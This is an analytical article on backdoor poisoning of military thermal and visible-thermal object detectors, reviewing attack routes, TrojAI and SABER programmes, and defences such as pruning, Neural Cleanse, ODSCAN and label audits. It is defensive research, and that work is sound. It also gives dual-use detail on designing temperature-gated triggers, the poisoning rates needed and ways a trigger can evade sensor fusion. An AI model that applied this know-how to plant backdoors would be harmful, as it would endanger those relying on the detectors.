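Armies have few labelled images. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes military datasets as often small and sensitive, and public sources as offering little variety. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* that this scarcity may lead armed forces to train on open data or adapt an existing model, either of which could contain a backdoor. The team, mostly from Norway's defence research establishment, describes an attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site, imitates the site of a genuine dataset, or bribes a company that labels data. Their experiment used computer network traffic, but the same routes exist for thermal images.

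Small datasets also reduce the attacker's work. Poisoning 5 percent of a 2,000-image set takes 100 images. One percent of the Army collection is about three videos, which someone could alter in a copy and share again. But a developer with only 2,000 images can have someone check each one.

Some developers fill the gap with artificial images. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) describes generating 20,000 thermal-looking scenes by turning false-colour backgrounds grey and giving computer models of drones a glow of random strength. The paper warns that the backgrounds are not physically accurate. An attacker who tampered with a shared vehicle model or image generator could put a trigger into thousands of such scenes. But the detector would learn an imitation of heat, as happened with the pasted grey blocks, and might not respond to a real warm plate.

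Poisoning a military detector may be difficult because public data is a poor fit for military use. A detector trained on ten vehicles in a desert would need more training before an army could use it in a forest, and the army would probably film its own vehicles and label the images on a closed network. To poison those images, an outsider would need help from an employee or contractor and would have to match the camera's band, image format and labelling rules. Further training on clean images might also weaken a backdoor in the original model, but how much it would weaken a thermal trigger is unknown.

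An insider could still plant a trigger on a closed network. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that people with legitimate access can insert triggers more easily than outsiders can. Their paper is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors at IARPA, the research agency of the U.S. intelligence services. They also consider it impractical for a single organisation to check all the public data and outside models it relies on.

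The acceptance tests an army runs before buying a detector seldom include the trigger, but they can still expose a backdoor that lowers accuracy on images without it. This may happen if the backdoor has to respond to a marking only a few pixels in size, as it would be at long range. Poisoning a military detector therefore looks most plausible for a supplier who controls much of the training data and wants to affect detection at short range, for example by a guard camera or a small drone.

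### What have official programmes tested?

TrojAI began work in 2020 on how the buyer of a finished model can decide whether to trust it. Its test teams built thousands of clean and poisoned models for researchers to examine. The two object-detection rounds contained 918 models in total. Some triggers removed, relabeled or moved a box, and others added one where there was no object. A trigger could affect one object or every object of its class in the image, much like the object-affecting and range-affecting triggers in the thermal tests.

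The programme also built image classifiers with backdoors that depended on colour instead of temperature. A patch of a certain shape caused an error only if it was, say, red. To make triggers selective, the test teams often added non-working triggers to training images and kept the correct labels. Yin and colleagues made their thermal backdoor depend on temperature in the same way, so the method also works outside thermal imaging. But the programme apparently included no thermal images or combined sensors, so its results don't show whether heat makes a backdoor easier or harder to plant.

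IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a hypothetical poisoned model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing but classifies anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The example is for a colour camera, and an ordinary cloth patch would barely show in a thermal image.

TrojAI's researchers also examined backdoors that work only some of the time. Reese and colleagues point out that these can still be useful to an attacker if the model encounters the trigger often. This is true if one error is enough, such as a false alarm. Hiding a vehicle is harder, because a camera captures it in many frames. If the detector misses the marked vehicle in 90 percent of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of missing it in 20 frames in a row is about 12 percent. Neighbouring frames are usually similar, so the real chance would be higher. The vehicle's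 chance of escaping notice would also depend on whether the system raises an alarm after one detection or waits for several.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, runs a newer programme meant to test whole military systems in the field, called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). According to DARPA's *SABER* page, researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI in simulations or well-controlled surroundings, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. The agency therefore considers the risks to battlefield systems largely unknown.

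SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan lasting about two years. After four months of preparation, a red team spends nine months attacking driverless ground vehicles in four exercises, then does the same with drones. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the supply of training data.

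The drone exercises could come close to testing thermal triggers. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the drone carries colour and thermal cameras, and the attacking team has to consider effects on several sensors. The agency also plans to test poisoned data, but it does not guarantee that the defending team will retrain its models on the attackers' data.

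SABER's results may never become public in detail, because participants in the exercises need security clearances and DARPA has to approve any publication. The programme is also fairly young. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. No exercise results appear to be public yet, but given the secrecy, that is weak evidence about whether any attack has worked.

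### A backdoor for colour and thermal images together

The closest published experiment with combined sensors is the digital attack by Jiao and colleagues, which paired a colour texture with a thermal checkerboard of 8 by 8 squares. With 5 percent of the data poisoned, the model assigned the false class to 86.58 percent of the marked object's pixels on the FMB street scenes and 85.12 percent on a second dataset, MFNet.

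FMB has only 1,220 pairs of training images, so poisoning 5 percent of them means poisoning about 61 pairs. The attack needed more poisoned data on MFNet, where poisoning 1 percent gave a success rate of 39.11 percent, compared with 68.53 percent on FMB. The choice of false class made a moderate difference on FMB, where the success rate was 88.38 percent for labeling the car as road and 80.29 percent for labeling it as sky.

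The optimised texture helped most when there was little poisoned data. Jiao and colleagues compared it with a cartoon of Hello Kitty, in colour in the visible image and in grey in the thermal one. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, the cartoon reached 65.49 percent on FMB and 81.40 percent on MFNet. At 10 percent, it did slightly better than the optimised texture on MFNet. With enough false labels, a model can apparently learn almost any distinctive picture as a trigger.

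The team also made the trigger nearly transparent, with the texture at a tenth of its full strength and the checkerboard at a fifth. It still reached 85.13 percent on FMB with 5 percent of the data poisoned, but only 24.68 percent with 1 percent poisoned. On clean images, the standard score for how well the predicted areas match the real ones fell from 49.75 to 45.07 percent at the 5 percent poisoning rate.

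These results probably don't extend to distant vehicles. The default trigger measured 45 by 45 pixels, and Jiao and colleagues poisoned only objects with at least twice the trigger's area, or 4,050 pixels. The tank-sized vehicle at 2 kilometres covers about 400 pixels, a tenth of that. Shrinking the trigger to 15 by 15 pixels lowered the success rate to 78.30 percent, and the vehicle would still fall slightly short of the 450-pixel minimum for that size.

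The team describes the trigger as physically feasible but did not build one to test this. To match the full-strength version, some squares would have to look as cold as the coldest thing in view and their neighbours as hot as the hottest. Each square was less than 6 pixels wide, and heat would spread from the hot squares into the cold ones. The nearly transparent version suggests that weaker contrast might be enough, but it also had perfectly sharp edges. The visible texture and the checkerboard would also have to line up in the two cameras.

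An imperfect checkerboard might not stop the attack, because the visible texture was the dominant part of the trigger. But a successful physical test would then mostly show that the model had learned a colour trigger. To find out what the thermal part contributed, testers would have to present each part alone, by day and by night.

### When does a second sensor help?

A second sensor gives the most protection when it has its own detector, trained separately, and one detection is enough to report a vehicle. Suppose a poisoned thermal detector misses a marked vehicle 95 percent of the time. A clean colour detector misses it 20 percent of the time by day and 90 percent at night. If their errors are independent, the whole system misses the vehicle this often:

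| Rule | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector is enough | 19% | 86% |
| Both detectors must agree | 96% | 99.5% |

By day, the colour camera removes most of the backdoor's effect under the first rule. At night, when thermal imaging is most useful, the camera contributes little and the system depends on the thermal detector. Requiring both detectors to agree makes the system easier to blind, because a backdoor in either one is enough.

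The first rule, which accepts a report from either detector, is vulnerable to false alarms. TrojAI included triggers that make a detector report objects that don't exist, so poisoning one detector could fill the screen with false vehicles. Which rule is safer depends on whether missed vehicles or false alarms would do more harm.

Many systems combine the sensors earlier. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) distinguishes detectors that merge the images, the features computed from them, or the final predictions. A model that merges images or features learns from both sensors using a single set of labels, so one falsified label corrupts what it learns from both. The model also learns to rely on whichever sensor makes the trigger easier to recognise, which may be why the colour texture dominated in Jiao and colleagues' experiment.

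An attacker may be able to ignore one of the sensors. *BadFusion* (2024) describes a backdoor in a system that combines a camera with LiDAR, where the trigger appears only in the camera image. Merging the two kinds of data weakened ordinary multicoloured triggers, because different pixels of the trigger survived in each scene. *BadFusion* therefore used a single-colour patch, placed where the LiDAR returned many points. A warm plate is also nearly uniform, so fusion might not weaken a thermal trigger much either, but no one has tested this with a thermal camera.

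The clothing in the 2026 study evades visible-thermal detectors with a colour pattern and a thermal pattern that don't overlap. Those detectors had no backdoor, but the clothing shows that one object can carry separate markings for two cameras. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes another attack that fools visible-infrared detectors by exploiting how objects are misaligned between the two images. Merging images can therefore introduce a weakness that neither camera has by itself.

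Temperature gating could force a combined model to use the thermal image. If a signboard looks the same to the colour camera whether it is warm or cool, and only the warm version comes with false labels, the model can tell the two cases apart only by heat. The colour camera would then offer little protection, even in daylight, because the model would have learned to ignore a car that the camera shows clearly. This prediction is based on how training works, and testing it would require paired images of a real heated sign.

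Two thermal cameras in different bands could help against some markings. *FDCT* (2025) trains a target classifier on a set of 461 paired mid-wave and long-wave images of military vehicles. In sunshine, metal tape could look bright in one image and dark in the other, which might stop it from triggering the backdoor or draw an operator's attention. A heated plate, however, would look warm in both images.

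## Can a poisoned thermal detector be found and repaired?

Yin and colleagues tested three existing defences on their poisoned detectors: pruning and fine-pruning, which are meant to remove a backdoor, and Neural Cleanse, which is meant to reveal one. None of them solved the problem. All the tests used detectors poisoned with pasted grey blocks, so there is no evidence of how any defence would work on a detector that had learned the heated sign.

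### Pruning and fine-pruning

Pruning deletes some of a network's neurons, the units that pass signals from one layer to the next. If a backdoor depends on neurons that are nearly inactive on ordinary images, deleting those neurons should disable it and do little other harm. Fine-pruning adds further training on clean images to repair any damage.

Yin and colleagues picked one detector at random from the digital temperature-gating experiment. It had learned to miss cars that carried a patch in the hottest range. The team deleted neurons in the deepest four, six or eight layers, then trained each pruned version on clean images for 20 rounds. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy and success rates in percent:

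| Neurons deleted | Pruned: people | Pruned: cars | Pruned: success | Fine-pruned: people | Fine-pruned: cars | Fine-pruned: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 81.7 | 95.41 | – | – | – |
| 50% in four layers | 77.3 | 80.9 | 95.41 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 9.24 |
| 95% in six layers | 74.4 | 74.5 | 95.42 | 22.7 | 33.9 | 13.28 |
| 50% in eight layers | 26.2 | 42.7 | 63.33 | 23.7 | 34.8 | 65.44 |
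| 80% in eight layers | 10.0 | 14.9 | 0.00 | 21.3 | 34.5 | 19.65 |
| 95% in eight layers | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 24.9 | 29.4 | 14.14 |

Pruning alone was not useful at any setting. With four or six layers pruned, the backdoor worked as well as before. With eight, the success rate fell, but so did the detector's ability to find anything. The zeros in the last two rows do not show that pruning removed the backdoor, because a detector that scores 0.1 percent on cars finds almost none even when they are unmarked, so there is almost nothing to count toward the success rate.

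Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, who also wrote *BadDet+*, saw the same collapse in colour images. Their *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that pruning brought the success rate of relabelling attacks below 50 percent only when it also ruined normal detection. For disappearance attacks, the success rate rose with heavier pruning, because it counts every marked object that the detector misses, and a ruined detector misses nearly everything. The thermal study's 0 percent and the rising rates in colour images therefore reflect much the same failure.

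The fine-pruning results are stranger. A detector that had lost half the neurons in four layers still scored 77.3 percent on people and 80.9 percent on cars. Further training on clean images should have preserved or improved those scores, but they fell to 19.3 and 25.2 percent. The same training raised the scores of a detector that pruning had destroyed to 24.9 and 29.4 percent. All nine fine-pruned versions ended up between 19 and 27 percent on people and between 25 and 38 percent on cars, regardless of their scores before the extra training. That training probably caused this, perhaps because the learning rate was too high or 20 rounds were too few. It would then have overwritten much of what the detector had learned, including the backdoor, which could explain why the attack's success rates fell to between 9 and 65 percent.

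When Dunnett and colleagues fine-pruned colour detectors, the detectors stayed accurate but kept their backdoors. On a set of everyday photographs, the median detector kept 97 percent of its clean accuracy, and the attack still succeeded 94.7 percent of the time. On traffic signs, accuracy rose slightly and the attack succeeded 74.7 percent of the time. The thermal test is therefore poor evidence that fine-pruning removes a backdoor or that it has to ruin the detector. Repeating the test with gentler training could show whether fine-pruning can remove the backdoor and leave the detector usable.

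### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, an algorithm searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that class to almost any image. A clean model usually needs a fairly large pattern for every class. In a poisoned model, the trigger is a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class, so the pattern for that class should be unusually small. The anomaly index measures how unusual it is:

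$$\text{index}=\frac{|s-m|}{1.4826\,d}$$

Here $s$ is the size of the pattern for one class, $m$ is the median size over all classes, and $d$ is the median distance of the sizes from $m$. If five classes need patterns of size 100, 110, 90, 105 and 30, then $m$ is 100, $d$ is 10, and the class with the pattern of size 30 has an index of 4.7. The method flags any index above 2.

Yin and colleagues report an index of 1.22 for a detector with an object-affecting trigger and 1.77 for one with a range-affecting trigger, so neither was flagged. But these indices are for the class "car", and both backdoors made the detector label cars as people. Neural Cleanse normally looks for a small pattern in the class that the attacker wants the model to output, which here is "person". The team gives a few indices for other classes, all for the object-affecting detector. These are below 1.1, so those classes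 would not have been flagged either.

A more basic problem is that Neural Cleanse was built for classifiers, which give each image a single label. To adapt it to a detector, the team cut the objects out of the FLIR images and labelled each cutout separately. A cutout of a car leaves out most of the street around it, including a strip several metres away. The method also has no obvious way to represent a disappearance attack, because "nothing there" is not a class. Its failure here shows that this adaptation doesn't work, but a search designed for detectors might do better.

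### Defences built for detectors

Several such defences now exist, and none appears to have been tried on thermal images.

ODSCAN searches for a patch that makes a detector miss or mislabel objects. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, it takes a few hundred seconds to scan a model. It correctly classified 94 percent of a set of 304 clean and 290 poisoned detectors, compared with 61 percent for older methods. But in tests by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reported in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, it classified all 216 poisoned detectors as clean.

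ODSCAN is designed to find a single-colour patch that turns one particular class into another, but the attacks in those tests affected all the objects in a scene, and some used patterned triggers. The object-affecting thermal trigger fits this description much better, since it is a plain block that turns cars into people. A thermal image also has only one channel, so there are fewer colours to search. ODSCAN could well work better on such a detector than on the ones it failed on, but the range-affecting strip would probably be harder to find.

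Wang and colleagues propose a method that identifies poisoned detectors without searching for the trigger. In a clean detector's raw predictions, before it discards most of them, the classes appear in about the same proportions as in the training data. Poisoning shifts these proportions even on images without the trigger. By measuring this shift on clean images, the team correctly classified 97 percent of 288 detectors as clean or poisoned. This figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because they chose the alarm threshold that worked best on those same detectors.

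On another 360 models, which included more ordinary relabelling and disappearance attacks, the method's AUROC averaged 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A developer of thermal detectors would need trustworthy class counts for comparison, because counts from the poisoned dataset include the attacker's false labels, which could hide part of the shift.

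Dunnett and colleagues repair a detector by training it against imitation triggers. For each clean image, an algorithm picks an object that the detector finds reliably. It then searches for a faint change inside the object's box that makes the detector miss or misclassify the object. The change can be at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels. The researchers then train the detector to find the object despite the change. The easiest changes to find often exploit the same weakness as the backdoor, so this training also weakens the backdoor.

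The method needed 500 clean images for the everyday photographs and 100 for the traffic signs. It lowered the median success rate to 16.3 percent on the photographs and 3.7 percent on the signs, compared with 94.5 and 65.3 percent for the best of the standard methods. It also reduced the detector's clean accuracy by up to a tenth. The rates for disappearance attacks remained higher, at 37.9 and 25.1 percent. The method's changes stay inside the object's box, so there is no particular reason to expect it to remove a backdoor whose trigger stands beside the car. Ordinary further training on the clean photographs left the success rate at 94.5 percent, so adapting a borrowed detector to new thermal images may not erase a backdoor.

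Other defences treat the images and leave the detector unchanged. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) makes 45 damaged copies of each image, using 15 kinds of distortion at three strengths, and restores each copy with an image-generating model. It then runs the detector on all the copies and keeps the objects detected in enough of them. Attack success rates fell from 65–99.9 percent to 0–28 percent. Disappearance attacks again had the highest remaining rates.

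This defence might work less well against a plain warm patch. Zeng and colleagues found that changing an image's contrast barely disturbed the trigger, and that single-colour triggers were more resistant than patterned ones, although success rates still fell by more than 60 percent. The restoring model was trained on colour photographs, so it might add details that no thermal camera would record. Speed is another obstacle, because a camera running at 25 frames a second would require 1,125 restorations a second.

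*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that checks each incoming image by pasting a stop sign into it at many points. Detectors recognise stop signs almost anywhere in an image, but near a trigger that makes objects disappear, they miss the stop sign too. When the sign covers the trigger, normal detection resumes. Combined with a second test that blends different backgrounds into the image, the method reached an average AUROC of about 0.90 on 42 poisoned detectors. The two tests require roughly 80 extra runs of the detector per image. A thermal version would need a different object, because a stop sign at a uniform temperature loses its lettering and red colour in a thermal image.

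All these results come from colour images and from attacks that each team chose itself. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, ran more than 3,000 experiments with image classifiers, and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the test set-up. ODSCAN's fall from 94 percent accuracy to missing every poisoned detector is an example of this.

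### Checking the labels around warm and cool patches

A thermal trigger has to obey the physics of heat, which suggests some checks that the colour defences don't include. None of the checks below appears to have been tested as a defence on a poisoned thermal detector.

A developer who has the training data can look for the poison itself. Abbasi and colleagues consider data cleaning effective against many attacks that combine a visible patch with false labels, and the plain thermal trigger is an attack of this kind. If a fraction $q$ of the images is poisoned and someone inspects $n$ of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned image is

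$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With 1 percent poisoned, 300 images are enough for a 95 percent chance. With 5 percent poisoned, 60 are enough.

The inspector also has to recognise the poisoned image, but a car without a label looks like an ordinary mistake. Software could help by marking every evenly warm or cool patch on or near a vehicle, so that labelling errors can be compared with and without a patch. If annotators missed 3 percent of the cars without a patch and 75 percent of the cars with one, carelessness could not explain the difference.

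Temperature gating makes the comparison harder because images with counter-example triggers are labeled correctly. In the digital gating experiment, Yin and colleagues put working triggers into 15 percent of the data and counter-examples into 5 percent, so about a quarter of the patched images would show no labeling error. Sorting the patches by brightness would separate the two groups.

A pasted block may also be too uniform, since every pixel has exactly the same value, even in a block of 200 pixels. The pixels of a real plate would often differ by about one grey level. The camera in the outdoor tests has a noise level of just under 0.06 °C, and one grey level corresponds to about 0.1 °C in a scene that spans 25 °C. However, real images also contain perfectly uniform areas, mainly where the picture is pure black or white, and image compression can make the difference harder to detect.

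An audit of the training data would miss attacks that leave every label correct. It would also find no suspicious evenness if the attacker had filmed a real heated sign. For a range-affecting trigger, the inspector would have to check labels well away from the patch. A company that buys a finished detector usually has no training data to audit.

Høyheim and colleagues automated part of such an audit for computer network traffic. They calculated how much each input contributed to the model's output for each record, grouped similar records, and looked for a group in which one input mattered far more than usual. This worked when 1 percent of the records contained the trigger. Their model had only 121 inputs, each with a fixed meaning, whereas a warm patch can cover different pixels in every image. The method would therefore need considerable changes to work on thermal images.

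Høyheim and colleagues note that once developers have found the poisoned examples, they can either correct the labels or discard the examples, and then retrain. Correcting labels takes a lot of work, while discarding examples loses data. For a thermal detector with a few thousand training images, either is probably more dependable than repairing the network.

### Changing the brightness of a scene

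Darkening or brightening an image could shift a patch's brightness outside the range that triggers a backdoor, allowing the detector to find a car that the backdoor had hidden. A car detected only in the altered image is therefore worth a closer look.

An ungated backdoor would probably pass this check, because it works with patches of many brightness levels. Ordinary detectors are also sensitive to how an image is scaled, so they would detect some unmarked cars at one scaling and miss them at another. Testers would have to run a clean detector on the same images and look for cars that only the suspect detector misses.

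The closest method tested on detectors is SCALE-UP, which multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. It assumes that predictions caused by a trigger survive this change better than ordinary ones. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, its AUROC averaged 0.46 to 0.48 for every combination of detector and dataset, slightly worse than guessing. A temperature-gated backdoor should instead make predictions change too easily. A tester who doesn't know whether the backdoor is gated therefore wouldn't know whether stable or unstable predictions are suspicious.

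### Sweeping a test patch through temperatures and positions

Testers can also supply the patch themselves. They would place a plate on or beside a car, change the plate's temperature in steps, and record how often the suspect detector and a clean detector miss the car. If the plate only hides part of the car, both detectors should miss the car about equally often at every temperature. A gated backdoor should make the suspect detector's misses jump within one temperature range, while an ungated one should raise them across most of the temperatures tested.

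Testing could sensibly start on a computer with pasted blocks. The gates in the digital experiments were 64 grey levels wide, so eight test levels spaced 32 apart would put two in every gate. Liu and colleagues' 144-position test showed that position also matters. Eight brightness levels, 144 positions and three patch sizes make 3,456 versions of each scene. At 100 images a second, testing 20 scenes would take about 12 minutes.

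An outdoor sweep is much slower. Testing ten temperatures and five positions on 20 cars would take 1,000 set-ups, so testers would have to concentrate on whatever looked suspicious on the computer. They still need the outdoor test, because a detector that learned a real sign with soft edges might ignore a block pasted into an image.

Yin and colleagues ran something like a small sweep from the attacker's side when they showed their outdoor detectors the same sign at two temperatures. The success rates differed by more than 85 percentage points, so a tester with the right sign would have noticed the backdoor at once. A defender, however, has to guess the trigger's shape, and a sweep with a plain rectangle could miss a checkerboard or a pattern of several warm spots. A sweep could also raise a false alarm if hot plates confuse the detector for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and even comparing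 it with a clean detector might not rule that out.

### Keeping the temperature readings

If a camera can save calibrated readings, developers can store them alongside each training image. An attacker who pastes a grey block into the image leaves the readings unchanged. Converting the readings again with the camera's original settings should produce a picture without the block, and subtracting that picture from the training image would reveal the block. This comparison could be the most direct test for digital poisoning of thermal data.

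Public thermal datasets seldom include the readings and settings needed to check images against the readings, and an attacker with access to the readings could alter them too. The check would also miss a real object that the attacker placed in front of the camera, because the image and the readings would agree.

The temperature readings remain useful after the detector is in service. If the detector misses a car next to a warm board, investigators can look up the board's apparent temperature and set a test plate to match. The display image gives only a grey level. If the camera's error is several degrees, they would have to test a range around the recorded value. Fixes to the camera's processing can make the grey level more consistent, but they don't record the temperature.

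### Comparing with a second sensor

Operators could run a separately trained colour detector alongside the thermal one, log every disagreement, and check whether the thermal detector's misses cluster around a particular kind of warm or cool object. This would also work for a trigger that nobody had thought to test, provided the car is visible to both cameras.

A single disagreement is weak evidence of poisoning, since thermal detectors also miss cars for ordinary reasons, such as thermal crossover. At night, the second sensor would have to work in the dark, as LiDAR does. The comparison can also fail if developers label paired images once and train both detectors on the same false labels. It also can't show why the thermal detector missed a car, so investigators would still have to return to the site with a test plate and a clean detector.
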